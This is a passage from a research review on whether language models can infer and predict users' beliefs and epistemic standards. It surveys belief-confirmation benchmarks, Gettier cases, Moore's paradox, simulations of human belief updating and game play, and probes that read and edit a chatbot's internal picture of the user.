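The models might fail at belief confirmation because they can't do it, or because they are answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim make a good case for the second explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (August 2026). They ran KaBLE's confirmation task on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also varied the wording, using 18 expressions that include "I believe that", "I suppose that", "I was told that", "I am 60% confident that" and "I seriously doubt that".

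The gap for each expression is the models' accuracy on true claims minus their accuracy on false ones. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 28 percentage points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was minus 14, so the models were more accurate when the claim was false.

The negative figure is what one would expect from a model that checks the claim instead of answering the question. Suppose a user seriously doubts that the Earth goes round the Sun and asks, "Do I seriously doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun?" A model that checks the astronomy finds that the claim is true and is likely to answer no. If the user doubts something false, the facts support the doubt, so the model is less likely to answer no. Checking the claim therefore produces a positive gap for beliefs and a negative one for doubts.

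The meaning of "remember" may also contribute to the result for "vaguely remember". In ordinary English, nobody can remember that something happened if it didn't, so a model's refusal to confirm that a user remembers a falsehood is defensible, even though the benchmark counts it as wrong.

When users said they were 0 to 80 per cent confident of a claim, the five largest models were right at least 73 per cent of the time and usually more than 90. At 100 per cent confidence, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. Perhaps the models interpret "I am 80 per cent confident" as a report about the speaker and "I am 100 per cent confident" as a claim about the world.

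Nguyen and Salim then used another language model to classify a sample of the models' written reasoning. In 43 per cent of the sample, the model mainly checked the claim. When the claim was false, these answers were right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. This is only a correlation, since some feature of a question could cause both the checking and the mistake. To test whether checking causes mistakes, they added an instruction to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false claims.

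| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

An instruction not to check facts gives the model no information about what the user believes, so it would not have helped models that couldn't separate the user's belief from the truth of the claim. The rise from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent suggests that the models mostly had this ability but were doing the wrong task, which Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. Saxena and colleagues got a similar result by reminding models to consider a character's mental state.

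The right answer is yes in every item of the confirmation task, so anything that makes a model more agreeable will raise its score. Nguyen and Salim shuffled the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". They suggest that later studies include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would detect a model that agrees with everything. Even when fact-checking was forbidden, the models got about a fifth of the false beliefs wrong, so task confusion may not explain all the errors. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models or longer conversations.

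### What the attention experiment adds

The experiment with instructions does not show what happens inside the model. When a language model computes its next token, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. For questions with a false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of attention on the claim just before the model answered. In all ten models, this share was larger when the answer was wrong. The difference was statistically significant in nine models, and remained so in all nine after Nguyen and Salim controlled for the claim's length.

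They then reduced the model's attention to the claim while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 per cent. As a control, they gave the model the same statements but asked whether the claim was true, so the right answer for a false claim was no. Accuracy on these questions fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. So the model could still judge the claim when asked, and the intervention had not just made it say yes more often.

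In Qwen 3.5 9B, the same intervention raised average accuracy by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The other eight models showed smaller, mixed or no effects. The results are good evidence that attention to the claim contributes to the mistake in one small model. In the others, the extra attention may be a side effect of fact-checking, or the fact-checking may depend on parts of the model that this intervention doesn't change.

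A developer could tell a chatbot never to check facts when users state beliefs, but Nguyen and Salim acknowledge that this might also stop it from making corrections that users need. The instruction would also do little to help the chatbot model users' epistemologies. It can confirm that Ingrid and Marcus both believe in zinc lozenges just by repeating what they said, but it has to consider their reasons to judge whether either of them knows that the lozenges work.

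### Which concept of knowledge models use

Few dispute that knowledge requires truth. Someone can believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can know it, because the capital is Canberra. Linguists therefore call "know" a factive verb. Most models in the KaBLE study had a weak grasp of this requirement. Dolan reports that when a user claimed to know something false, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction. They usually tried to verify the statement or rejected it without commenting on the word "know".

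The models were also inconsistent with nested claims. For example, if James knows that Mary knows that a bridge is closed, then the bridge is closed. Some of the best models, such as Gemini 2 Flash, did well on such questions. But even models that answered correctly sometimes relied on the fact that knowledge implies truth, and at other times dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

On the traditional philosophical account, knowledge requires justification as well as truth, so someone who correctly guesses that a coin has landed heads does not know that it has. An experiment in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) shows what goes wrong when a model of other minds leaves out justification. Participants watched animations of a player moving through a maze to reach one of four gems. Locked doors blocked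 the way to some of the gems, and the keys could be inside closed boxes. Participants couldn't see into the boxes and didn't know what the player thought was in them.

One group of participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, such as "The player believes box 1 may contain a blue key or a red key." Two larger groups rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true. Ying and colleagues compared the ratings with the output of LaBToM, their language-augmented Bayesian theory of mind. LaBToM uses a language model to translate each English sentence into a logical formula, but isn't itself a language model. It then goes through every combination of goals and starting beliefs the player might have, and gives more weight to those that make the player's moves sensible. If the player walks straight past boxes 1 and 2 towards box 3, for example, the player probably expects to find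 the right key in box 3.

LaBToM needs exact definitions of belief and knowledge. Where Pr(A, φ) is the probability that person A gives to a statement φ, it uses these:

A believes φ if Pr(A, φ) ≥ 0.75

A knows φ if A believes φ and φ is true

Ying and colleagues chose the 0.75 threshold, and the thresholds for words such as "might" and "likely", to fit the participants' ratings. Under these definitions, knowledge is just true belief. Suppose Ingrid and Marcus are both 80 per cent sure that zinc lozenges shorten colds, Ingrid because of trials and Marcus because of four friends. If the lozenges do shorten colds, the definitions count both of them as knowing it, despite the difference in their evidence.

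When the sentences were translated by hand, LaBToM's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with people's, but the correlation was only 0.31 for sentences about what the player knew at the start. A scenario in which the player heads confidently for box 3 shows why. Before the player opened the box, participants rated the sentence "The player does not know which box contains a red key" as more likely than not to be true. LaBToM rated it as less likely than not, because the player seemed to have a firm belief that could easily be true. The participants seem to have required the player to have looked in the box, or to have some other justification. The correlation was 0.89 for sentences about what the player knew at the time of rating, presumably because by then the player had often looked in the relevant boxes.

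The experiment also included two older language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Overall, they matched people's ratings much less well than LaBToM did, with correlations of at most 0.52 and 0.23 respectively. But on the sentences about initial knowledge, GPT-4o reached 0.51 with one of the prompts, better than LaBToM. GPT-4o may have picked up something closer to the ordinary concept of knowledge. This evidence is weak, though, because there were few such sentences and the correlation fell to 0.31 when the prompt also included examples of people's ratings.

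### Gettier cases

Even justified true belief may not be enough for knowledge. Suppose Ingrid looks at a station clock that shows ten past four, and it is ten past four. Unknown to her, the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, and it is justified because station clocks are normally reliable, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because she is right only by luck. Examples like this are called Gettier cases, after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who used them to challenge the traditional account of knowledge in 1963. The general public is less consistent. People tend to say that someone knows less often in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones, but in some versions of the story most of them still say that the person knows.

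Gettier cases would be a good way to find out which concept of knowledge a language model uses, but no published study seems to test models on them directly. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies philosophers' definitions to the question of whether a language model itself can know things. A direct test could give models and people pairs of new stories in which Ingrid reads the correct time from a clock, with the clock working in one story and stopped in the other. If a model said that Ingrid knew the time in both stories, that would suggest that it ignores this kind of luck. A third version, in which she guesses the time correctly, could test whether the model also ignores justification.

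### Moore's paradox

Researchers have directly tested a related puzzle about belief. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that there is something absurd about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it may be raining without the speaker realising. But someone who says that it is raining implies that they believe it, and this speaker then denies believing it. To see what is wrong, a listener has to consider the speaker's state of mind as well as the weather.

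In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on sentences of this form, using 200 different statements. In each case, a woman called Robin sincerely makes the statement, and the model has to say whether it makes sense. As a group, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more often than plain contradictions ("The side gate is closed, but it isn't"). People rank the three types in the same order.

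The models did more than recognise a familiar string of words. Rephrasing the sentence, or putting other material between its two halves, generally didn't make them more likely to accept it, but changing the situation did. In one version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." This makes sense because Robin isn't vouching for the worksheet. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted the sentence 53 points more often here than when Robin asserted it, while acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points.

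So the models gave sensible answers. Zheng and colleagues then tried to find out whether they reached them by reasoning about Robin. They gave the models a list of situations and asked how likely she was to say various things in each. Separately, they gave the models something Robin had said and asked how likely she was to have been in each situation. If a model interprets people by thinking about what they would say, its answers should be related like this:

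P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

This is Bayes' rule, with what Robin says as the evidence. If Robin would never say a sentence in a certain situation, hearing that sentence should rule the situation out.

In one situation, Robin has good engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say the skywalk was not safe, and would not say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when many of the same models were told that she had said that, they included this situation among the possible explanations. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. With reasoning on, models accepted 27 to 58 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out, depending on the model family.

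Zheng and colleagues also used the skywalk answers to compare two rules, one allowing people to assert only what they believe and the other allowing them to assert only what their evidence justifies. Most models' predictions fitted the first rule better. This shows how the models predict Robin will talk, but not which standard they apply to their own claims. The prediction is fairly reasonable, since people often say what they believe in spite of the evidence.

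Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recall a rule about Moore's paradox instead of working out what Robin must be thinking. Moore's name appeared in more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku. This evidence isn't conclusive, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and without people's answers to the same questions it is hard to say how consistent a human listener would be. Still, a model may get the answer right because the puzzle was in its training data, as with the classic false-belief stories, and tests that use Gettier cases will have the same problem.

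## Comparisons of models' predictions with how real people judge evidence

The most direct test of how well a language model understands a user starts with an experiment in which real people weighed evidence or advice. The researcher gives the model the same material, along with facts about one participant, and asks it to predict that person's answer. The prediction is correct if it matches what the person said, even if the person's answer was unreasonable.

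Researchers usually test how well a model predicts people's judgements of evidence with a participant-conditioned prompt, in which they give the model a real person's survey answers and ask it to respond as that person. With a direct prompt, they ask for the model's own judgement, with no persona. If a model responding as a devout Catholic gives a different answer from that Catholic, it has predicted the person wrongly, whereas a different answer to a direct prompt reflects the model's own standards and may well be right.

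### Scientists and spiritual leaders

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) used both kinds of prompt to repeat two experiments on trust. Study 1 repeated an experiment that Hoogeveen and colleagues published in 2022, in which people in 24 countries read impressive-sounding nonsense about, for example, "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". Each statement was attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader, and people rated its credibility from 1 to 7.

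Guan selected 301 of the 10,195 participants, balanced by country and by how religious they were. The participant-conditioned prompt gave the model one participant's country and answers to questions about religion, such as how often they prayed. The model then rated the same two statements, from the same two speakers, that the participant had rated.

People rated the scientist's credibility 4.34 on average and the spiritual leader's 3.69. The table shows the scientist's rating minus the spiritual leader's, so a negative number means the spiritual leader was rated more credible.

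| | Original statements, as participant | Original statements, direct | Physics wording, as participant | Physics wording, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | – | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 | +0.53 |
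| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 | −0.46 |

None of the models reproduced people's preference for the scientist. When they answered as participants, four favoured the spiritual leader and the other two rated the speakers about equally. With direct prompts, all six favoured the spiritual leader.

Guan then replaced the New Age vocabulary with physics terms like "entropy" and "decoherence" and kept the statements just as empty. Most of the models then favoured the scientist, mainly because they rated the spiritual leader lower. Guan concludes that the models match the speaker's role to the vocabulary. People may do this too, as well as respecting scientists in general, but nobody has asked people to rate the physics versions.

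The models' preference predicts people's judgments poorly. It is easy to defend as a standard for judging testimony, since expertise in particle physics doesn't give anyone authority on faith and empathy. But people apparently give scientists some credibility outside their own field, and the models failed to predict this even with 301 real profiles. The profiles didn't mention attitudes to science, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about people in general.

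The two largest differences in the table are weaker evidence than they look. With direct prompts, there were only four distinct questions for each wording, and the models gave nearly the same answers each time. Qwen and Llama rated the scientist's original statements 1 on every trial, so those figures come from a handful of judgements repeated hundreds of times. Each wording also had only two statements, and other statements might produce a different result.

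### An expert who has no explanation

Study 2 is closer to the problem of Ingrid and Marcus because it measures a change in belief. It repeats an experiment by Davoodi and Lombrozo on claims that people believe without knowing the mechanism, such as that God answers prayer or that the moon causes tides. Participants rated their confidence in the claim from 1 to 7. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief had answered a question about the mechanism with either "It's unknown" or "It's a mystery", and rated their confidence again.

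Guan gave six models the profiles and beliefs of 1,004 participants. The models matched the participants' starting confidence well. For religious beliefs, people averaged 5.39 and the models' averages ranged from 5.08 to 5.49. For scientific beliefs, people averaged 5.93 and the models' averages ranged from 5.27 to 6.02. This was not very difficult, because the prompt included the fact that the participant held the belief and how religious they were. The models did not match the changes in confidence as well.

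| Average change in confidence | Religious, "unknown" | Religious, "mystery" | Scientific, "unknown" | Scientific, "mystery" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.61 | −0.61 | −1.00 | −1.13 |
| Six models, as participants | −0.63 to −0.12 | −0.25 to +0.09 | −1.24 to −0.61 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

People lost 0.61 points of confidence in a religious belief when an expert called it a mystery, but the models predicted almost no loss. For scientific beliefs, four of the six models predicted a larger loss than people reported.

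Guan also calculated how much more the word "mystery", compared with "unknown", damaged scientific beliefs than religious ones. For people the difference was 0.10 points, with a standard error of 0.14, so it may well be zero. For the models it was between 0.40 and 0.94. The models seem to have applied a common idea, that mystery is acceptable in religion and embarrassing in science, to individuals who mostly did not reason that way.

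The direct prompts can't show whether the models hold this double standard themselves, because without a persona their average confidence in the religious beliefs started at only 2.10 to 3.38, which left it little room to fall. That low starting confidence does rule out the explanation that developers have trained the models never to doubt religion.

When Guan asked three of the models for their confidence again without mentioning an expert, it moved by no more than 0.13 points, which suggests that repeating a question has little effect by itself. Asking the religious and scientific questions in separate conversations instead of the same one barely changed the results for Haiku and Sonnet, but order mattered within a shared conversation. Haiku's confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 0.83 points when science came first and by 1.95 when it came second. The direction of Guan's finding therefore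 looks more reliable than the exact numbers.

The participants were largely Christian Americans, and they were predicting their own reactions to an imaginary expert. Their confidence might move differently after a real conversation. The models also had to reply with a number only, so they couldn't reason in writing first, which helped on several of the theory-of-mind tests. And because Guan compares averages, the results don't show how often a model was right about a particular person. (Guan's third study, on informants with a record of accuracy, has no human comparison.)

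### Predicting a belief and predicting a change

Other researchers have found that a model can be good at one of these and bad at the other. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. They then tested how well six models could simulate each person from demographic and personality data.

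The models failed to reproduce people's starting views. Given the real starting views, five of the six models no longer erred systematically in one direction when predicting the final ones. This is encouraging, but the test is undemanding, because a model can be right on average without correctly predicting which people will move towards a view and which will move away from it.

All six models also predicted too many neutral positions, and they predicted that people would change their minds more often, but by less, than they really did. The models could not rank the comments by how convincing people had found them. The ranking failure is the most relevant here, because a language model that can model someone's epistemology should be able to predict which arguments will convince them.

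The results probably differ from Guan's because the models had different information about the people. Guan's prompts stated the belief and gave the person's religious views, so the starting point was easy to establish, while Pohl and colleagues' profiles contained little about the topics under discussion. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), which built "digital twins" of 341 people from the same sort of information, also found that the twins' beliefs changed differently from the people's. It cites a more successful project by Park and colleagues, whose simulations, based on interviews with about 1,000 people, reproduced people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Richer information clearly helps models predict what someone believes, though repeating an answer after two weeks tests stability and involves no new evidence.

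A model that gives realistic survey answers also may not predict well what would change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compares how lifelike simulated survey answers are with how accurately they reproduce the effects of experimental interventions. The two kinds of error followed different patterns across models and datasets. The models also overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between beliefs and actions was 0.11 in the human data, but 0.39 in the simulated data with a basic prompt and 0.75 with an elaborate reasoning prompt.

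*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a similar distortion. Its digital twins did better on the definitions of various fees than the consumers they represented, and conservatism was more strongly linked to opposing price regulation among the twins than among people. The twins made people's politics look too consistent, much as Guan's models separated science and religion too sharply. A chatbot with the same tendency would be most likely to misjudge a user with an unusual combination of views, such as a churchgoer who wants claims tested in randomised trials.

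Random variation also makes simulated changes of mind harder to measure. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that 8.1 per cent of people's answers switched sides when they took the same survey again after ten days. Several existing methods of simulating people with a Qwen model produced switches in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of answers, although nothing had happened to change anyone's mind. With a Gemma model, most methods produced fewer switches than people did. Without a control like Guan's repeated question, a researcher could easily mistake this noise for persuasion, or miss how rigid a simulation is.

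### Assuming that people are rational

A language model might also misjudge people by overestimating how well they reason. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with gambles. Suppose Marcus can have $40 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $100. The gamble's expected value, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, is $50. A simple rational model predicts that people always choose the option with the higher expected value, but plenty of people would take the $40.

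The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each with choices from at least 15 people. They tested forward prediction by asking models to predict what a person would choose, given what that person values and knows. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational model and 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rational model. Results were similar when models predicted the share of people who would choose each option instead of one person's choice.

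Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but still poor. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people actually chose.

Inverse prediction works in the other direction, from what someone does to what they value. Someone who takes a single red sweet and leaves a bag containing a blue one and a green one probably likes red sweets a lot. Someone who was offered nothing except the red sweet has revealed very little. The standard way to model this inference starts with a slightly unreliable chooser:

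P(choosing option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Here Uⱼ is the total value of everything in option j, and the sum in the denominator covers all the options. The chooser is more likely to pick better options but can make mistakes. An observer who sees the choice can then use Bayes' rule to infer the values that would make it likely.

In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular item. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rational method's. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with the rational method's and 0.97 with people's. In a harder version, which used electric shocks instead of sweets, people's rankings matched the rational method's less closely, and GPT-4o's correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the method's (0.74).

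People don't choose very rationally, but they interpret each other's choices as if they did, and GPT-4o made the same error. The error is hard to notice if human raters judge a simulated person by whether it seems lifelike, because they will compare it with their own belief that people are more rational than they are.

The gambles came with every probability stated, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a source. The finding therefore applies to epistemology only by analogy. A model that overestimates people's reasoning might predict that a careful trial will change users' beliefs more than it does, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

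### Later tests with games

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) included some newer models in its study of the game "guess the number". Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction, often two-thirds, of the average.

Winning depends on how far the other players think ahead. As *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) explains, random guesses would average 50, so a player who expects them should pick 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, but most people stop after one or two steps.

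Alekseenko and colleagues gave five models the conditions of 16 earlier experiments with people, including a description of the opponents in each. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, an account of the study from HSE University, the researchers' own institution, concludes that the models often play "too smart" and lose. The table gives average guesses from four of the experiments with 18 players. The "best guess" column shows the number that would have hit the target exactly if the other 17 players had averaged what people did, and is not from the study.

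| Target and opponents | People | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average, undergraduates | 27.1 | 13 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds, undergraduates | 36.7 | 24 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds, first-year economics students | 29.3 | 19 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
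| Two-thirds, game theory conference | 19.0 | 12 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The models guessed lower than people in 18 of the 20 cases. But anyone who wants to win has to guess lower than the average, so this alone doesn't show that the models overestimated their opponents. Their guesses were higher than the best guess in nine cases and lower in eleven. Only Llama guessed too low every time. Against first-year economics students, four of the five models underestimated their opponents, assuming the models were playing to win.

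The prompt is ambiguous because it also described the model as having the same skills and knowledge as its opponents. This could mean that the model was supposed to play like a typical student, in which case its low guesses are mistakes. The study is better evidence that models play too strategically when standing in for people than that they overestimate people when predicting them.

The results on user models are partly encouraging, because the models predicted that different kinds of people would reason differently and got the direction right. All five models guessed lower against the conference audience than against the economics students, and the audience had in fact guessed lower than the students. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 21.0 against people with low scores on a test of reflective thinking and 5.4 against those with high scores.

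*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games. Models often play closer to the textbook solution than people do, but they can also be more cooperative, so "more rational than people" is too simple a description. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, where a purely selfish player never cooperates, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent.

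In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes play a game in which four players can each put money into a shared pot over several rounds, which gives them a chance to revise their opinions of each other. People typically start by contributing about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo attributes this to the models never updating their beliefs about the other players. These are fairly old models with at most 32 billion parameters, so current frontier models may behave differently.

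### How sure other people are

Two users can hold the same opinion with very different degrees of certainty. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, tested whether eight models could estimate a person's certainty from conversations. The conversations were video calls between strangers, negotiations over camping supplies, and chats with a booking service. After the video calls, for example, each stranger rated how much they liked the other. The researchers converted this rating into a probability, which the models had to predict from the transcript.

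The researchers scored the models' predictions by how much of the variation between people they explained, where zero means a model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The models' raw estimates scored far below zero. After the researchers used 100 examples to correct the scale of the estimates, the best result was about 7 per cent, for GPT-4o on the booking chats. On the video calls, the models averaged 0.5 per cent.

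People scored only 2.7 per cent on the video calls after the same correction. The conversations evidently contain few clues, perhaps because strangers are polite to each other, so the low scores are weak evidence of the models' limits. The ratings are also an odd measure of certainty, because someone who gives a new acquaintance four out of seven may be completely sure that they feel lukewarm.

For the same calls, Sicilia and Alikhani also asked the models to estimate the gap between how much one person thought the other liked them and how much the other really did. The real gaps varied a lot, but the models' estimates clustered near zero, as if both people saw the situation the same way. The weaker models in the tailor and surgeon game made a similar mistake by treating their own information as shared.

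### Following a standard and knowing whose it is

In most of these experiments, a model has to work out from a profile or a conversation how someone judges evidence, then apply that standard to a new case. A wrong prediction could come from either step. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the second step separately by telling models which standard to use.

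One of their standards is a modified version of Bayes' rule that the economist David Grether proposed. In terms of odds it is:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

If α and β are both 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A person with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and one with β above 1 reacts too much. A person with α below 1 gives too little weight to what they had reason to think beforehand. In the earlier example, the patient's chance of sickness rose from 20 to 43 per cent under Bayes' rule. It would rise to only 30 per cent with β at 0.5, and to 69 per cent with β at 2.

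Cheng and colleagues turned criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a game. A model played the court, received the evidence in three instalments and decided each time whether to convict. One standard in the experiment was Bayes' rule, and another kept the court's belief close to a fixed starting point, however strong the evidence was. After a first instalment that favoured the prosecution, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0 per cent of cases under Bayes' rule and in 26.1 per cent under the other standard.

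The large models generally changed their verdicts in the direction that each standard predicts. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the six, did not do so consistently. Extra training helped small models, reducing the average error in Llama's beliefs from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, for versions of the standards that it had not seen in training.

This is good evidence that large models can reason in ways that depart from Bayes' rule when someone spells out how. They followed such instructions imperfectly, since the order of the evidence still affected their verdicts when they were told to follow Bayes' rule, which should make order irrelevant. The tests of large models mostly checked the pattern of verdicts rather than exact credences, because the correct credence is hard to calculate when pieces of evidence overlap.

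GPT-5 was tested in both this experiment and Guan's. It could follow an unusual standard described in the prompt, but it misjudged how religious people would respond to an expert when it had only their profiles. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but together the results suggest that models find it harder to work out a person's standard than to apply it. For example, predicting Marcus's reaction to the zinc trial is easy if the prompt includes the fact that he ignores trials and trusts his friends, but inferring this from his earlier messages is hard.

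Cheng and colleagues also tried to match real verdicts from 446 court sessions at the Old Bailey. They used a statistical procedure to estimate α and β for each session's judge from the verdicts, then put these numbers in the prompt. With the stronger models, this matched 4.7 to 9.1 per cent more of the verdicts than a prompt that described the judge as a character. This is useful for simulating people, but the models only had to use the numbers, not infer them. The numbers also may not describe any one person's epistemology, since juries decided the verdicts.

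Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, collected 216,000 comments, reviews and messages from 26,000 real people and had models predict what a given person would write. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 9.5 out of 100 for capturing the main points of the real response. After the researchers trained it to infer the person's state of mind before writing, including their beliefs, values and position on the issue, it scored 13.2. In a live test, 56 per cent of 111 participants rated the trained model's response as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

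Thinking about the person improved the predictions, as it did with the sesame paste. But the training covered six aspects of a person's state of mind, and none was what the person would accept as evidence. The closest was communication style, which includes whether someone offers evidence for their claims, but many people demand evidence from others without ever offering any themselves.

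## What models' internal activations show about their picture of the user

When a model makes a wrong prediction about a person, it may lack information about the person's standards, or it may have the information and not use it. The second problem is probably common, because reminders to think about the other person raised scores on several theory-of-mind tests. The model's answer doesn't show which problem occurred, but researchers can sometimes tell by examining its activations.

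### Reading an attribute and editing it

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a display the researchers built that shows people, as they talk to a chatbot, what it has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model that is now several generations old.

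Training a probe requires conversations with users whose attributes are known, so Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of them by playing, say, a teenager or a man. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its final token. They did this separately for each layer, which is one of the successive stages of the model's computation. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

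P(user is an adolescent) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀h₅₁₂₀)

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and the function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for adolescents and low for everyone else. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute.

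A probe can succeed even if the model makes no use of what the probe reads. Someone who asks about retirement is likely to be older, and the activations will carry traces of the word "retirement" whatever the model does next. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers edit the activations and see whether the answer changes. The weights of a probe define a direction, v, and the edit moves the activations along it:

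h′ = h + Nv

N sets the strength of the edit. For each user attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, with edits in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 which answer went with which kind of user. GPT-4 matched 93 to 100 per cent of the pairs correctly.

Some edits changed the chatbot's factual claims as well as its recommendations. Asked about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After its internal picture of the user was edited towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A wrong guess about a user can therefore affect what a model presents as fact.

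Chen and colleagues got the results above with a second set of probes, which they trained on the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These probes read the attributes slightly less accurately than the first set, but edits based on them worked more often. Evidently, a direction that separates users well is not always the one the model uses.

### What the model infers and who the user is

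Chen and colleagues trained their probes to recover the attribute assigned to each invented user. But a model can misjudge a user, and a probe trained on the true attribute may then be wrong about what the model inferred. To address this, Choi, Huang and colleagues measured what they call revealed beliefs in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They continued the conversation with a question, such as where to renew a driving licence, and checked what the model assumed in its answer. If the model gives directions to an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

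Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that studies the internal workings of AI systems, trained a decoder instead of a separate probe for every attribute. The decoder is a second copy of the language model that receives the first copy's activations and answers questions about them in words, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" In the training examples, a hidden instruction described the user and the model's answer relied on that description. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 79,000 examples passed a first check that the answer did rely on it. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it couldn't read the description directly.

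They then tested the decoder on real conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. Its predictions matched the participants' actual gender 61 per cent of the time and Llama's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. A good decoder should match the model's belief more often than the truth, because it should reproduce the model's mistakes about the user.

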